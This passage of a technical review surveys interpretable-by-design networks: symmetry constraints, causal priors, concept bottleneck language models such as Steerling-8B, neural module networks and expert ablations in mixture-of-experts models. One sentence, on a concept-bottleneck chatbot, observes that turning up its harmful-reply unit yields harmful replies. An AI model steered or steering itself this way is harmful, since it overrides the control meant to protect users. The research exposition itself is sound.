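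Wang and colleagues tested a network whose output stays the same when an image is rotated by a quarter turn or reflected. On printed digits it was 92.5% accurate, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary convolutional network. Its accuracy was 63% on 6s, 76% on 9s and above 93% on every other digit. The overall accuracy slightly exceeds the predicted ceiling of 90%, probably because a rotated 9 isn't quite a 6 in some fonts. On handwritten digits, the network also lost accuracy on 2s and 5s, which can resemble each other when flipped, a problem that a designer thinking only about 6 and 9 would have missed.

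For numerical predictions, the lowest possible error depends on how much the true values vary within an orbit. If two equally common inputs must get the same output but their true values are 0 and 10, the best output is 5, and the average squared error on those inputs can't fall below 25.

An extrinsic symmetry sets no such lower bound on error, because the data never contain two conflicting answers, but it can still make a task harder. Wang and colleagues trained a simulated robot to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, using a network that treated mirror images alike. They coloured the two sides of the workspace in different shades of grey, so a mirrored scene never occurred. The network could succeed only by learning which shades belonged to which side. It succeeded 71.5% of the time, against 99.5% for an ordinary network. Wang and colleagues had earlier found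 cases in which extrinsic symmetry helped, so its effect needs to be tested on the task itself.

An incorrect symmetry is easier to detect than a wrong causal graph because no trainable part of the network can compensate for it. The experiments on symmetry had no concept layer, so they don't measure concept quality or the effect of corrections. In a model with a concept layer, a person could in principle correct the errors caused by the wrong symmetry. If the concept encoder ignored half turns, it would give a 6 and a 9 the same score for "loop at the bottom". Someone looking at the picture could set that concept to the right value, and the label predictor could then tell the digits apart.

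### Constraints that data can override

A designer who isn't sure of a causal graph can give it limited influence. Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, combine two predictions of the concepts after a correction. A neural network predicts them from the image, and a causal model predicts them from the correction and the graph, without seeing the image. The combined probability is proportional to

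(network's probability)^(1−α) × (graph's probability)^α.

The model ignores the causal prediction when α = 0 and relies on it alone when α = 1. If a wrong graph gives a concept a probability of 10%, while the network correctly gives it 90%, the combined probability is 71% when α is 0.3 and 15% when α is 0.9.

On ordinary test images, accuracy was highest with α at 0.3, even though the network's own concept predictions were nearly perfect. On upside-down images, where the network did badly, accuracy kept rising as α increased. Chen and Zhao set α to 0.9 for all unfamiliar images. On a task of adding two digits shown upside down, their model was 23 percentage points more accurate than the next best after one correction.

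These experiments assume that the graph is correct. Choosing α by testing it on held-out data should reduce the influence of a bad graph, but only if those data resemble the images the model will be used on. Chen and Zhao had no such data for the unfamiliar images, so they set α to 0.9 in advance, which made the constraint strongest where they couldn't test whether it was wrong.

Designers can also leave uncertain parts of the graph blank. *Use What You Know* (Reuter, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) studies models that estimate the effects of actions from a dataset and whatever causal knowledge a person can supply. For each pair of variables, the person enters 1 if they know the first causes the second, −1 if they know it doesn't, and 0 if they don't know. The causes can be indirect, so an expert can enter that smoking causes cancer without specifying every biological step.

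In a simple example with two variables, T and Y, raising T by 1 raises Y by 0.25 on average. Observations alone don't reveal which variable causes the other. Without a given causal direction, the model predicts an even mixture of the two possibilities, which is vaguer but doesn't rule out the true effect. Given the right direction, it predicts the right effect. A model that followed the wrong direction would predict that changing T does nothing to Y.

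### Concept lists built during training

Another way to avoid a wrong concept list is not to write one in advance. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, start with a frozen network and a large pool of unnamed features. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each activation using a few entries from a large dictionary. An unrestricted classifier, called the teacher, learns the task first. The method then builds a list of concepts that can reproduce the teacher's outputs:

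1. It finds the inputs on which the current list reproduces the teacher's output worst.
2. It looks for parts of those inputs that influence the teacher but not the current model, and collects the features active there.
3. It adds the feature that best accounts for the remaining difference, retrains the model and repeats the process.

For a single output, the score of a candidate feature is |c · R| / ‖c‖, where c lists the feature's activity on every input and R lists the differences not yet explained. Suppose R is (1, 1, −1, −1) over four pictures. A feature equally active on the first two pictures and inactive on the others scores 2/√2 ≈ 1.41, and one active only on the first scores 1. A feature equally active on all four pictures scores 0 because it can't distinguish them. This scoring keeps out many irrelevant concepts that a fixed list would retain.

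The features are named last, when only a few dozen are left to examine. On six image and two text datasets, the models stayed close to the teacher's accuracy while using about a tenth as many concepts as other methods that don't use human labels.

The method replaces a human concept list but can't repair one, so it doesn't help a doctor who needs the model to use particular clinical concepts. It also relies on the teacher, so if the teacher recognises lizards by the heat lamps in their tanks, the method may add a feature for heat lamps. Stammer and colleagues recommend that people check the proposed names and whether the model's use of each concept is justified, which is much more practical for a few dozen concepts than for thousands.

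## Language models trained with a concept layer

In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried to make a language model's neurons easier to read by changing one operation. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The new operation, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), makes the neurons in a layer compete. It multiplies each neuron's value by that neuron's share of the layer's exponentials:

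SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

If four neurons have the values 4, 1, 1 and 1, the first keeps about 3.5 and the others drop to 0.04. A meaning spread thinly over many neurons nearly disappears, so training favors giving it its own neuron.

The change raised the share of neurons that people could interpret. But the layer's output then went through a normalisation step, which rescales values to a standard spread, so 0.04, 0.02, 0 and 0 come out the same as 4, 2, 0 and 0. Some information appeared to pass through the network in small activations that this step scaled back up.

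People also had to work out what each neuron in a SoLU model meant. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that changes of this kind constrain how a model computes but not what its components mean. A concept layer supplies those meanings in advance.

### Concepts scored by sentence similarity

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added concept layers to existing language models, first to classify texts and then to write them. For classification, they asked ChatGPT to list concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews, which gave 208 to 476 concepts per dataset. Asking a language model whether each concept applies to each text would have taken about 267 million queries for the largest dataset.

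They used a sentence embedding model instead, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To score a concept against a text, they multiplied the two lists entry by entry and added up the results. This took about 1.6 hours for a dataset of 560,000 texts, whereas a language model needed 8.8 hours to label 1,000.

Similarity scores are rough, so Sun and colleagues corrected them with the class labels. For each text, they set negative scores and the scores of all concepts from other classes to zero. The correction raised accuracy by one to five percentage points on the four datasets. The final models came within 0.6 points of an ordinary fine-tuned model on two datasets and slightly beat it on the other two.

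This correction adds information about the correct class to the concept labels. One of the paper's examples is a negative review by a customer who enjoyed the lobster tails but found them too expensive. If that review were in the training data, the correction would set "amazing flavors" to zero, because the concept belongs to the positive class. After training, the concept's number would then measure something closer to "amazing flavors, in a review that is positive overall". Some of the gain in accuracy may come from this.

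A test of the concept "overpriced" gave a mixed result. When Sun and colleagues switched it off, 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive. Another language model classified 2,162 of those reviews, or 79%, as describing something as overpriced. In the rest, either the concept had responded to something else or the second model had misclassified the review. Crowdworkers rated how well a concept's name matched the texts that activated it most, giving an average of 4.1 out of 5. A comparison model averaged 2.8, but Sun and colleagues had trained it on only 1,000 labelled texts per dataset because of the cost.

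### Training the unlabelled part to forget

A short list of concepts can't contain everything a model needs to choose its next word, so for text generation Sun and colleagues put unlabelled units beside the concept layer. Gao and colleagues think this hybrid design gives up some faithfulness for capability. Like the hybrid image models, this model could learn to rely on the unlabelled units alone.

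To prevent this, they trained a linear classifier to read the concept from the unlabelled units, and trained those units to defeat it. The units' loss is

Σ pₖ log pₖ, summed over the concepts k,

where pₖ is the probability the classifier gives to concept k. With two concepts and logarithms in base 2, the loss is −0.08 when the classifier is 99% sure and −1 when it is undecided, so training pushes it towards even guesses. A linear classifier can miss information stored in scrambled form, but the model's final layer is linear too and would have trouble using it.

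Sun and colleagues then tested whether the concepts controlled the generated text. They set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, had the model generate 100 tokens without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check the topic or sentiment. The table gives percentages, and "forgetting" refers to the training against the classifier.

| Dataset and number of concepts | Concept recognised, no forgetting | Concept recognised, forgetting | Steering works, no forgetting | Steering works, forgetting |
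|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 | 96.8 | 96.4 | 57 | 82 |
| Yelp reviews, 2 | 98.3 | 98.6 | 69 | 95 |
| News, 4 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 52 | 85 |
| Encyclopedia topics, 14 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 21 | 76 |

Both versions recognised concepts almost equally well, but steering worked far better in the version with forgetting. A concept unit can therefore track its concept accurately and still have little influence on what the model writes. Sun and colleagues describe steering without forgetting as close to random. That description is fair for the film reviews, where guessing would succeed half the time, but less so for the encyclopedia topics, where guessing would succeed about 7% of the time.

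Sun and colleagues measured the quality of the text by its perplexity under another language model. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the other model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. For Yelp reviews, perplexity rose from 6.6 with an ordinary fine-tuned model to 13.0 with the concept model, while for encyclopedia topics it fell from 41.5 to 37.6. They consider differences of this size minor, since text that isn't fluent can have a perplexity of about 500.

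They also built a chatbot with two units that detect harmless and harmful questions and two that control whether the reply is harmless or harmful. Detection was 99.96% accurate, and steering succeeded 91% of the time. Anyone with access to the unit for harmful replies can also turn it up to get one.

### Steerling-8B

The models Sun and colleagues built for writing had at most 14 concepts, taken from the categories of each dataset. Steerling-8B, a language model Madsen and colleagues described in August 2026, has 33,732 concepts. Its developer, Guide Labs, has a commercial interest in the results because its business is based on the idea that interpretability has to be designed into a model.

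Guide Labs built the list of concepts from the training text. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model tagged each passage with words or phrases describing its subject, purpose and tone. This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. Guide Labs grouped the tags, removed poor groups and duplicates, and named the rest. It then trained a smaller model to recognise these concepts and used it to label about 11 billion passages. A later section covers a human study that tested a sample of the names.

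Most language models predict the next token. Steerling-8B fills in masked tokens instead, in blocks of 64. For each token, the main network produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers from which an ordinary model would calculate a score for every possible token. The concept layer first splits this list into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

- The known part, k, is a weighted sum of vectors, one for each named concept. The weight is the concept's activation, a number between 0 and 1.
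- The unknown part, u, is a similar sum over 101,196 concepts that the model forms during training and that have no names in advance.
- The residual, ε, is whatever remains: ε = h − k − u.

Several training methods push each part towards its intended role. The concept labels indicate only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so training combines the activations at the passage's tokens into the probability that at least one token expresses it. For example, three tokens with activations of 0.5 give a probability of 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. For much of training, the model often receives a known part built from the true labels instead of its own predictions, which limits how much extra information it can encode there. One loss trains the unknown part to reconstruct what the true named concepts leave out, and another penalizes linear correlation between the known and unknown parts. Training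 also drops the residual at random to reduce the model's reliance on it.

### Arithmetic that holds whatever the labels mean

The final step from hidden state to scores is linear, so the score of a token y splits in the same way:

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y,

where W_y is the list of weights for that token. The known part divides further into one contribution per concept, and the sum is exact.

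For example, a hidden state of only two numbers, h = (3, 1), gives a token with weights (1, 2) a score of 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. If k = (2, 0) and u = (0.5, 0.5), the residual must be (0.5, 0.5), and the three contributions to the score are 2, 1.5 and 1.5. If the known concepts are nonsense and k = (−4, 7), the residual becomes (6.5, −6.5), and the contributions are 10, 1.5 and −6.5, which still add up to 5.

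The residual is defined as the remainder, so the parts add up to the original hidden state whatever the labels mean. If a person lowers one activation and keeps the other parts, including the residual, fixed, the score changes by exactly the calculated amount. Recalculating the residual after the edit would cancel the change. The explanation is therefore causally faithful for this kind of edit, but semantic faithfulness, meaning that the names are right, requires separate evidence.

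Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each score comes from concepts by adding up the sizes of the contributions, ignoring their signs:

(|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|).

The concepts' average share was 85.1% after the main training run, 87.6% after a shorter second stage called mid-training, and 89.3% after training on instructions, so the residual's share fell from 14.9% to 10.7%. The measure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't give the share of the named ones. It is also little evidence of whether the names are right. In the two-number example, it is 70% for the first split and 64% for the one with nonsense concepts.

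Barbiero and colleagues tested how many named concepts the model depends on. They set the unnamed concepts aside and measured how much small changes to the input could alter the prediction without altering a chosen set of named concepts. A score of 0 means the chosen concepts account for every change in the prediction, and 1 means they account for none. About 500 concepts, or 1.5% of the list, were enough to bring the score below 0.1. When they switched off all but the 16 most active concepts, the prediction depended on exactly those 16, but the model performed worse.

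They conclude that the named concepts substantially mediate the model's predictions. But their test leaves out the unnamed concepts, so it can't show how much the full model's predictions depend on each group. The test also measures whether the chosen concepts span the directions in which the prediction can move, and enough random mixtures of those concepts would span them equally well.

### What the concept layer costs

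To find out whether a concept layer holds models back as they grow, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of smaller models: next-token models and diffusion models (the kind that fills in masked tokens), each with and without the layer. For each family they set four compute budgets and tried several model sizes at each budget, with larger models reading less text. They then fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each budget:

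lowest loss = a · C^α,

where C is compute. For next-token models, α was −0.060 without the concept layer and −0.070 with it. Ten times more compute therefore lowers the loss by about 13% without the layer and 15% with it. For diffusion models, α was −0.053 without the layer and −0.072 with it.

These fits give no sign that the layer's performance penalty grows with scale, but they probably don't mean that concepts help a model learn faster. The list of concepts is the same size in every model, so the layer makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters and 4% of Steerling-8B's. Madsen and colleagues explain that this handicaps the small models and makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is.

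The training compute for models with a concept layer covered a 31-fold range, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much as the top of that range. A version of the curve that also accounts for model size and amount of text predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is a good prediction so far beyond the range, but it doesn't show how much the layer raises the loss at full size. Measuring that would require a second 8-billion-parameter model trained in the same way without the layer.

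Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with six other open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, while the others had a mean of about 58% and ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. After instruction training, on a partly different set of benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6%, while five other models had a mean of about 45%. The models also differ in their data and training methods, so the concept layer's effect on scores could be larger or smaller than these gaps.

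The residual had a more obvious effect on capability. In models of about 1.5 billion parameters, removing it cut accuracy on HellaSwag from about 0.36 to 0.31. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible of four endings to a passage, so guessing scores 0.25. Removing the residual therefore eliminated nearly half of the model's margin over guessing. The loss on ordinary text was also clearly worse from the start. The share of the score that came from concepts rose to 100%, but only because nothing else contributed to it.

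Guide Labs had earlier described a design without a residual, which fed only k + u to the final step. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) reported in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that the learning curves with and without the concept layer almost overlapped. A later change to the unknown part may partly explain the difference. To save memory, Madsen and colleagues compressed the table of unknown concept vectors, which restricts u to 256 independent directions, while the hidden state in the test models had 2,304. Without a residual, the named concepts would have had to supply everything outside those 256 directions. The ablation result may therefore apply more to this compressed design than to concept layers in general.

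### Do the concepts match their names?

In one check of the concept names, Madsen and colleagues multiplied each concept's vector by the weights of every token to find the tokens whose scores it raises most. A language model then rated how well these tokens matched the concept's name and description on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means that some tokens fit but many are off topic, and 4 means that most fit. The average rating was 3.73 after the main training run, 3.77 after mid-training and 3.81 after instruction training.

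This is evidence about meaning, because the main training run never directly rewarded a match between a concept's vector and particular words. Mid-training included short phases that did, so the later ratings are less independent, although they hardly changed. The small models' ratings rose with the amount of training text, but Steerling-8B's ratings peaked near 4 in the first third of its main run and then slipped.

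Another experiment shows that developers can learn little about the quality of concept names from ordinary capability benchmarks. In test models, Madsen and colleagues gradually stopped replacing the models' concept predictions with the true labels. The models were as capable as before, but the rating of their concept names stalled at about 2.6, compared with 3.7 for models that kept receiving the true labels half the time.

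The rating measures how a concept affects the output, not whether the concept switches on in the right places. For that, Madsen and colleagues report the concept loss, the average error in predicting which concepts a passage contains. Steerling-8B's concept loss is 0.002, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many concepts a typical passage contains. Nearly every concept is absent from any given passage, so a low average is easy to reach. If each passage contained ten of the 33,732 concepts, a detector that gave every concept the same probability would score about 0.0027.

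The remaining measure, the independence loss, tracks linear correlation between the known and unknown parts. It fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in mid-training but rose to 2.86 after instruction training, so the two parts ended up more correlated than they started. Even a perfect result wouldn't rule out leakage, because a named concept can carry extra information and still be independent of every unnamed one.

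### Steering through the concepts

If a concept's vector matches its name, adding it to the hidden state should make the model write about that concept. Madsen and colleagues tested this with 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for writing quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, so it is low if either average is low.

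| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after main training | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept's name and description in the prompt, after main training | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the writing was worse. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of such edits from the model's training, which means the edits violated the researchers' own condition for a faithful explanation.

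Mid-training therefore included phases that added a concept's vector at the tokens expressing it. These phases rewarded the model for activating the concept and for raising the probability of words typical of it. In a separate comparison, a model given a shorter mid-training run without these phases had a combined score of 1.09, and adding the phases raised it to 1.19. Most of that gain came from better writing, as the concept score rose only from 1.21 to 1.24.

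The exact arithmetic doesn't predict the results of this kind of steering, because Guide Labs adds the vector at earlier layers and the rest of the network processes it before the split.

Removing a concept can also have side effects. A concept lowers the scores of some tokens, so subtracting its contribution raises those scores. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They now subtract only the positive contributions, which suppresses the publishing words without raising the scores of unrelated ones.

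### Isolating the residual

Steerling-8B's training rules discourage the residual from supplying what the concepts could supply, but don't rule it out. Suppose the correct score for a token is 10 and the concepts could supply 6 of it. If the residual learns to supply all 10 first, the error is zero, and the concepts aren't trained to supply their 6.

Barbiero and colleagues prevent this with a condition they call isolation. The concept part F(c) learns from its own errors, as if the residual did not exist, and so reaches 6. The residual r(x) then learns the remaining 4 by minimising

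loss(stop[F(c)] + r(x), y).

The function "stop" passes on the value of F(c) but blocks any training update from reaching the concept part. Switching off the residual therefore leaves exactly the model that training on concepts alone would have produced. Espinosa Zarlenga's benign leakage restricts what the residual contains but not how the residual affects the training of the concept part.

Their other condition, consistency, concerns edits. If a person changes the concepts from c to c′, the full model f should respond exactly as the concept part would alone:

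f(c′, x) − f(c, x) = F(c′) − F(c).

For example, if switching on "rain" adds 2 to the score of "umbrella" in the concept part, it should also add 2 in the full model. Without this condition, a residual that receives the concept values could cancel the edit.

Barbiero and colleagues compared four small language models with concept layers. All four used the same basic network, 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, and learned from simple short stories. One had no residual, one had an unrestricted residual, one imitated Steerling, and one had a residual built for isolation and trained for consistency. The last column of the table shows how much, on average, changing a concept changed the next-token probabilities.

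| Residual | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | More than ten times that of an ordinary model | Largest |
| Unrestricted | Within a small factor of an ordinary model | About a third of the largest |
| Steerling-like | Within a small factor of an ordinary model | Smallest |
| Isolated and consistent | Lowest of the four | About two thirds of the largest |

All four models recognised the concepts accurately, so recognition accuracy again did not show how much the concepts mattered. In the model with the isolated residual, changing a concept had the same effect whether the residual was on or off, as consistency requires. Barbiero and colleagues think this model wrote better than the Steerling-like one because its residual could reuse information about the concepts, which Steerling's rules discourage.

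They also argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". Their results support a weaker claim. When the isolated model's residual was switched off, its perplexity was about as bad as that of the model built without one, so its fluency came from the residual, which has no named concepts. Isolation lets anyone measure this dependence by comparing the outputs with and without the residual, but it doesn't explain what the residual adds.

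The Steerling-like model's last place depends partly on the test. The researchers changed concept activations directly in the other three models, but in this one they added concept vectors to early layers. They also measured how much probability each model gave to words related to a group of concepts. Switching the group from off to on more than doubled that probability in the model without a residual and in the isolated one, and raised it less in the unrestricted one. The contrast was sharpest in the Steerling-like model, where the probability rose from almost zero to about the same level as in the model without a residual.

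## Tests of whether separate modules do separate jobs

For each question, a neural module network assembles small networks, called modules, into a program that people can read. The sentence "All the dogs are black", for example, becomes

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs]))).

The "find" module is meant to locate every dog in a picture, "filter" to keep the black ones, and "count" to produce the two numbers to compare. If each module does its own step, a person can trace a wrong answer to the step that failed.

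### Right answers from modules that skip their steps

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked the intermediate steps. In their visual task, NLVR2, the model judges whether a sentence is true of two pictures. They supplied the correct program for every sentence, so a badly chosen program could not cause errors, but they trained the model only on whether its final answer was correct. For 536 test examples, experts marked the objects that each module should have picked out.

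The model with the most flexible count module got 71.2% of answers right, almost the same as the 71.7% of a similar network without modules. But its modules scored only 0.11 on F1, when the best possible score was 0.89. (The score can't reach 1 because the modules choose among boxes proposed by a separate object detector, which misses some objects.)

The flexible count module received the visual features of the objects and the output of the modules before it, so it could recognise and count the dogs itself, regardless of what "find" had selected. The simplest alternative adds up the probabilities that "find" assigns. If three dogs get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the count is 1.8, and training can correct it only by changing those probabilities. But a plain sum counts overlapping boxes twice, and 20 boxes at 0.05 each add 1 to the count. Subramanian and colleagues also tried a small count module, with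 fewer than 300 parameters, that learns to discount such boxes.

A word's vector can also give a module information about other words. In "red car", the language network's vector for "car" may already encode "red", so find[car] can return only the red cars, leaving nothing for filter[red] to remove. To prevent this, the researchers hid the other words when computing a module's input. They also tried training "find" and "filter" beforehand on another dataset with labelled objects.

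| Count module and other changes | Answers correct (%) | Module F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Plain sum | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Small | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Small, other words hidden | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| Small, labelled objects | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Small, both changes | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The best version gave up 2.5 percentage points of accuracy and still reached only about half the possible F1.

Models whose modules did their assigned steps properly did not always do better on new kinds of question. On longer programs and new combinations of visual modules, the model whose modules did their steps least faithfully tended to do best. On questions about written passages, the more faithful model did better. When Subramanian and colleagues trained a model on questions involving "maximum" and "greater than" and tested it on "minimum" and "less than", supervising the outputs of individual modules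 raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3.

### Learned routing compared with perfect routing

In a neural module network, the program decides which module runs. Many modular networks have to learn this too. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, generated data from known rules so that they could tell whether the learned division was right. In the simplest version, each example contains two numbers and a label c for the rule that combines them:

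y = α_c · x₁ + β_c · x₂.

There were between 2 and 32 rules, and every modular network had exactly one module per rule. The researchers compared four designs:

- a single network with no modules;
- a modular network that learns how much to use each module from the whole input;
- a modular network that learns this from the rule label alone, so the two numbers can't distract it;
- a modular network with perfect routing, in which each rule always goes to its own module.

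The experiments covered about 20,000 trained models, including versions built from attention and recurrent networks. Models with perfect routing performed best in most comparisons, and their advantage was largest when there were many rules. Networks that learned their routing from the whole input usually beat the single network, but only slightly. Showing the router only the rule label helped, though not enough to match perfect routing. The rule label was part of the input in every case, so all the modular networks could have represented the perfect division, but they did not learn it in training.

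A common failure was collapse, in which some modules hardly run and others handle several rules. Suppose there are four equally common rules. Two modules handle one rule each, a third handles two, and the fourth never runs. Knowing which module ran then provides 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify the rule. One of Mittal and colleagues' scores for poor specialisation is the missing share, 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A router that chose at random would score 1 despite using all four modules equally, so equal use is not evidence that modules have separate jobs.

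Collapse and poor specialisation both got worse as the number of rules increased. Mittal and colleagues did not tune the training settings or add the penalties for uneven use of modules that are often used to train large models, so better training might close some of the gap.

### How much separation it takes

Another way to encourage specialisation is to limit communication between modules. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two modules and showed each one a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could therefore specialise in its own digit and send the other module only one bit, indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

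Let p be the fraction of all possible connections between the modules that actually exist. A standard measure of structural separation is then

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

The measure of structural modularity is 0 when every neuron connects to every other and 0.5 when the modules are completely separate. To measure specialisation, Béna and Goodman retrained a small readout to report either digit from one module, looked for the weights needed to recognise each digit, and tested how a module's activity changed when only one digit changed.

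With 100 neurons per module, the readout and activity measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, when fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction between the modules remained. The weight measure rose earlier, but only slightly until Q reached about 0.4. At Q = 0.35, with about 18% of the possible connections between modules present, the modules could show little or no specialisation.

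A later paper, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), used modules of 25 neurons and again found only weak specialisation, even when Q was above 0.4. It also found that specialisation depended on more than the number of connections. Specialisation was stronger when each module received its own input. When both modules received both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise two digits by itself. Specialisation largely disappeared when the two digits were strongly correlated, because a module can then predict one digit from the other. Specialisation also varied over the steps of a single computation, as information passed between the modules.

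These thresholds come from a toy network and probably don't carry over to large models. But the experiments show that a network can look clearly divided on a wiring diagram even though its parts share most of the work. Training pressure can matter more than the wiring. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) made groups of neurons compete to process each image, and related classes then shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance.

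### What a routing record leaves out

Researchers can easily record which experts the router chooses in a large mixture-of-experts model, but these records don't necessarily show what job each expert does. For example, an expert that runs on most Arabic words may not specialize in Arabic.

But the expert's output on those words might be close to zero. Or it and another expert might both raise the score of the right next word, so that removing either one changes nothing. It might also be equally essential for Arabic and chemistry. The Arabic part of the record would look the same in all three cases.

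In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) gave each expert a reference vector and sent each token to the experts whose vectors it most resembled. These vectors show why the router picked an expert but, as Ternovtsii and Bilak acknowledge, not what the expert computes.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tested whether four usage statistics predict the effect of removing an expert. The statistics were how often the router selects the expert, the average weight it gives the expert when selected, the size of the expert's activations and how much those activations vary. The study used three open language models, OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which run four to eight of about 60 experts per layer on each token.

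With five layers per model, this made 60 combinations of statistic and layer. For each combination, the researchers went through 200 tokens. At each token, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on the statistic and recorded the change in the loss, then did the same for the lowest-ranked one. If the statistic measured importance, removing the highest-ranked expert should have increased the loss more. None of the 60 combinations showed this reliably. The average difference was always less than 0.23 of a standard deviation, and its sign changed from layer to layer.

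As a check on the method, Engmann and colleagues ranked experts by the weight the router gave them at that particular token. This predicted the harm only in OLMoE's last layer, with an effect of 0.231. They argue that the test could therefore detect a real signal. But one of the ordinary statistics had almost as large an effect, 0.222, in Qwen's last layer. They dismissed that result because a second statistical test did not meet the corrected threshold, but the check's second test also failed to meet it, with a p-value of 0.019 against a threshold of 0.01. The audit found no dependable predictor, but it might have missed a weak one.

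A further experiment suggests why the rankings were so uninformative. In OLMoE, the researchers removed up to seven of the eight active experts in a layer. In the five early and middle layers tested, removing seven experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083 nats, equivalent to an 8% fall in the probability the model gives the correct next token. When nearly any expert can be removed without much harm, no ranking can do much better than chance. In the last layer, the loss rose by 0.431 nats, equivalent to a 35% fall in that probability, and most of the rise came from a minority of tokens.

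Engmann and colleagues removed experts for one token at a time. Developers who shrink a model remove experts permanently and often retrain what remains, and the audit doesn't show that this approach fails. The models also had many spare experts, so usage statistics may be more informative in models with fewer experts.

### Removing families of experts from Command A+

A single expert may have a backup, so another approach is to remove a whole group of experts. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria did this with Command A+, an open model from Cohere, in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (June 2026). The model has 218 billion parameters, with 25 billion active for any token. The router selects 8 of 128 experts, and one more expert always runs.

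The researchers recorded which experts the router chose on labelled texts in six categories: mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. For each category, they formed a family of the 16 experts whose use was most concentrated on that kind of text. They fixed the families and their supposed jobs before removing any experts, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. They removed a family by setting its router scores to minus infinity, so that the router always chose other experts.

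A family counted as a module if removing it met two conditions. First, loss on the family's own kind of text had to rise by more than the average rise from removing 16 random experts, taken over about ten random draws, plus two standard deviations. Second, loss on any other kind of text could rise by no more than a third of the rise on the family's own kind.

The main test used articles from Wikipedia for the languages. The table gives the rises in nats.

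| Family removed | Rise on its own text | Limit from random removal | Largest rise elsewhere | A third of its own rise | Passes on these figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.60 | Yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.43 | Yes, by 0.002 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.21 | No |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.12 | Yes |
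| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.16 | No, by 0.009 |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | 0.03 | No |

Salomone and colleagues also applied a conservative version of the rule, which allows for sampling error. It compares the low end of the 95% confidence interval for the rise in perplexity on a family's own texts with the high end for the rise on other texts. Only the Arabic family passed. Removing it increased the model's perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49. For five of the six families, removal hurt performance on their own texts more than removing random experts did, so families usually failed because removing them also hurt performance on other texts.

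Several results depended on how the researchers measured damage. The Spanish family passed the test clearly on a different set of passages. The mathematics family looked selective when they measured the probability of correct solutions, but removing it lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on 25 mathematics problems and by 11 points on 80 general questions. These samples were small, and the 16-point drop amounts to four problems. Removing the code family did not change accuracy on 60 programming problems, although it made the text of such problems much harder for the model to predict.

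The main experiments used a compressed version of the model, with most weights stored in four bits each. A repeat at full precision gave almost the same results. The Arabic rise was 1.81 nats, and Spanish went from narrowly passing to narrowly failing.

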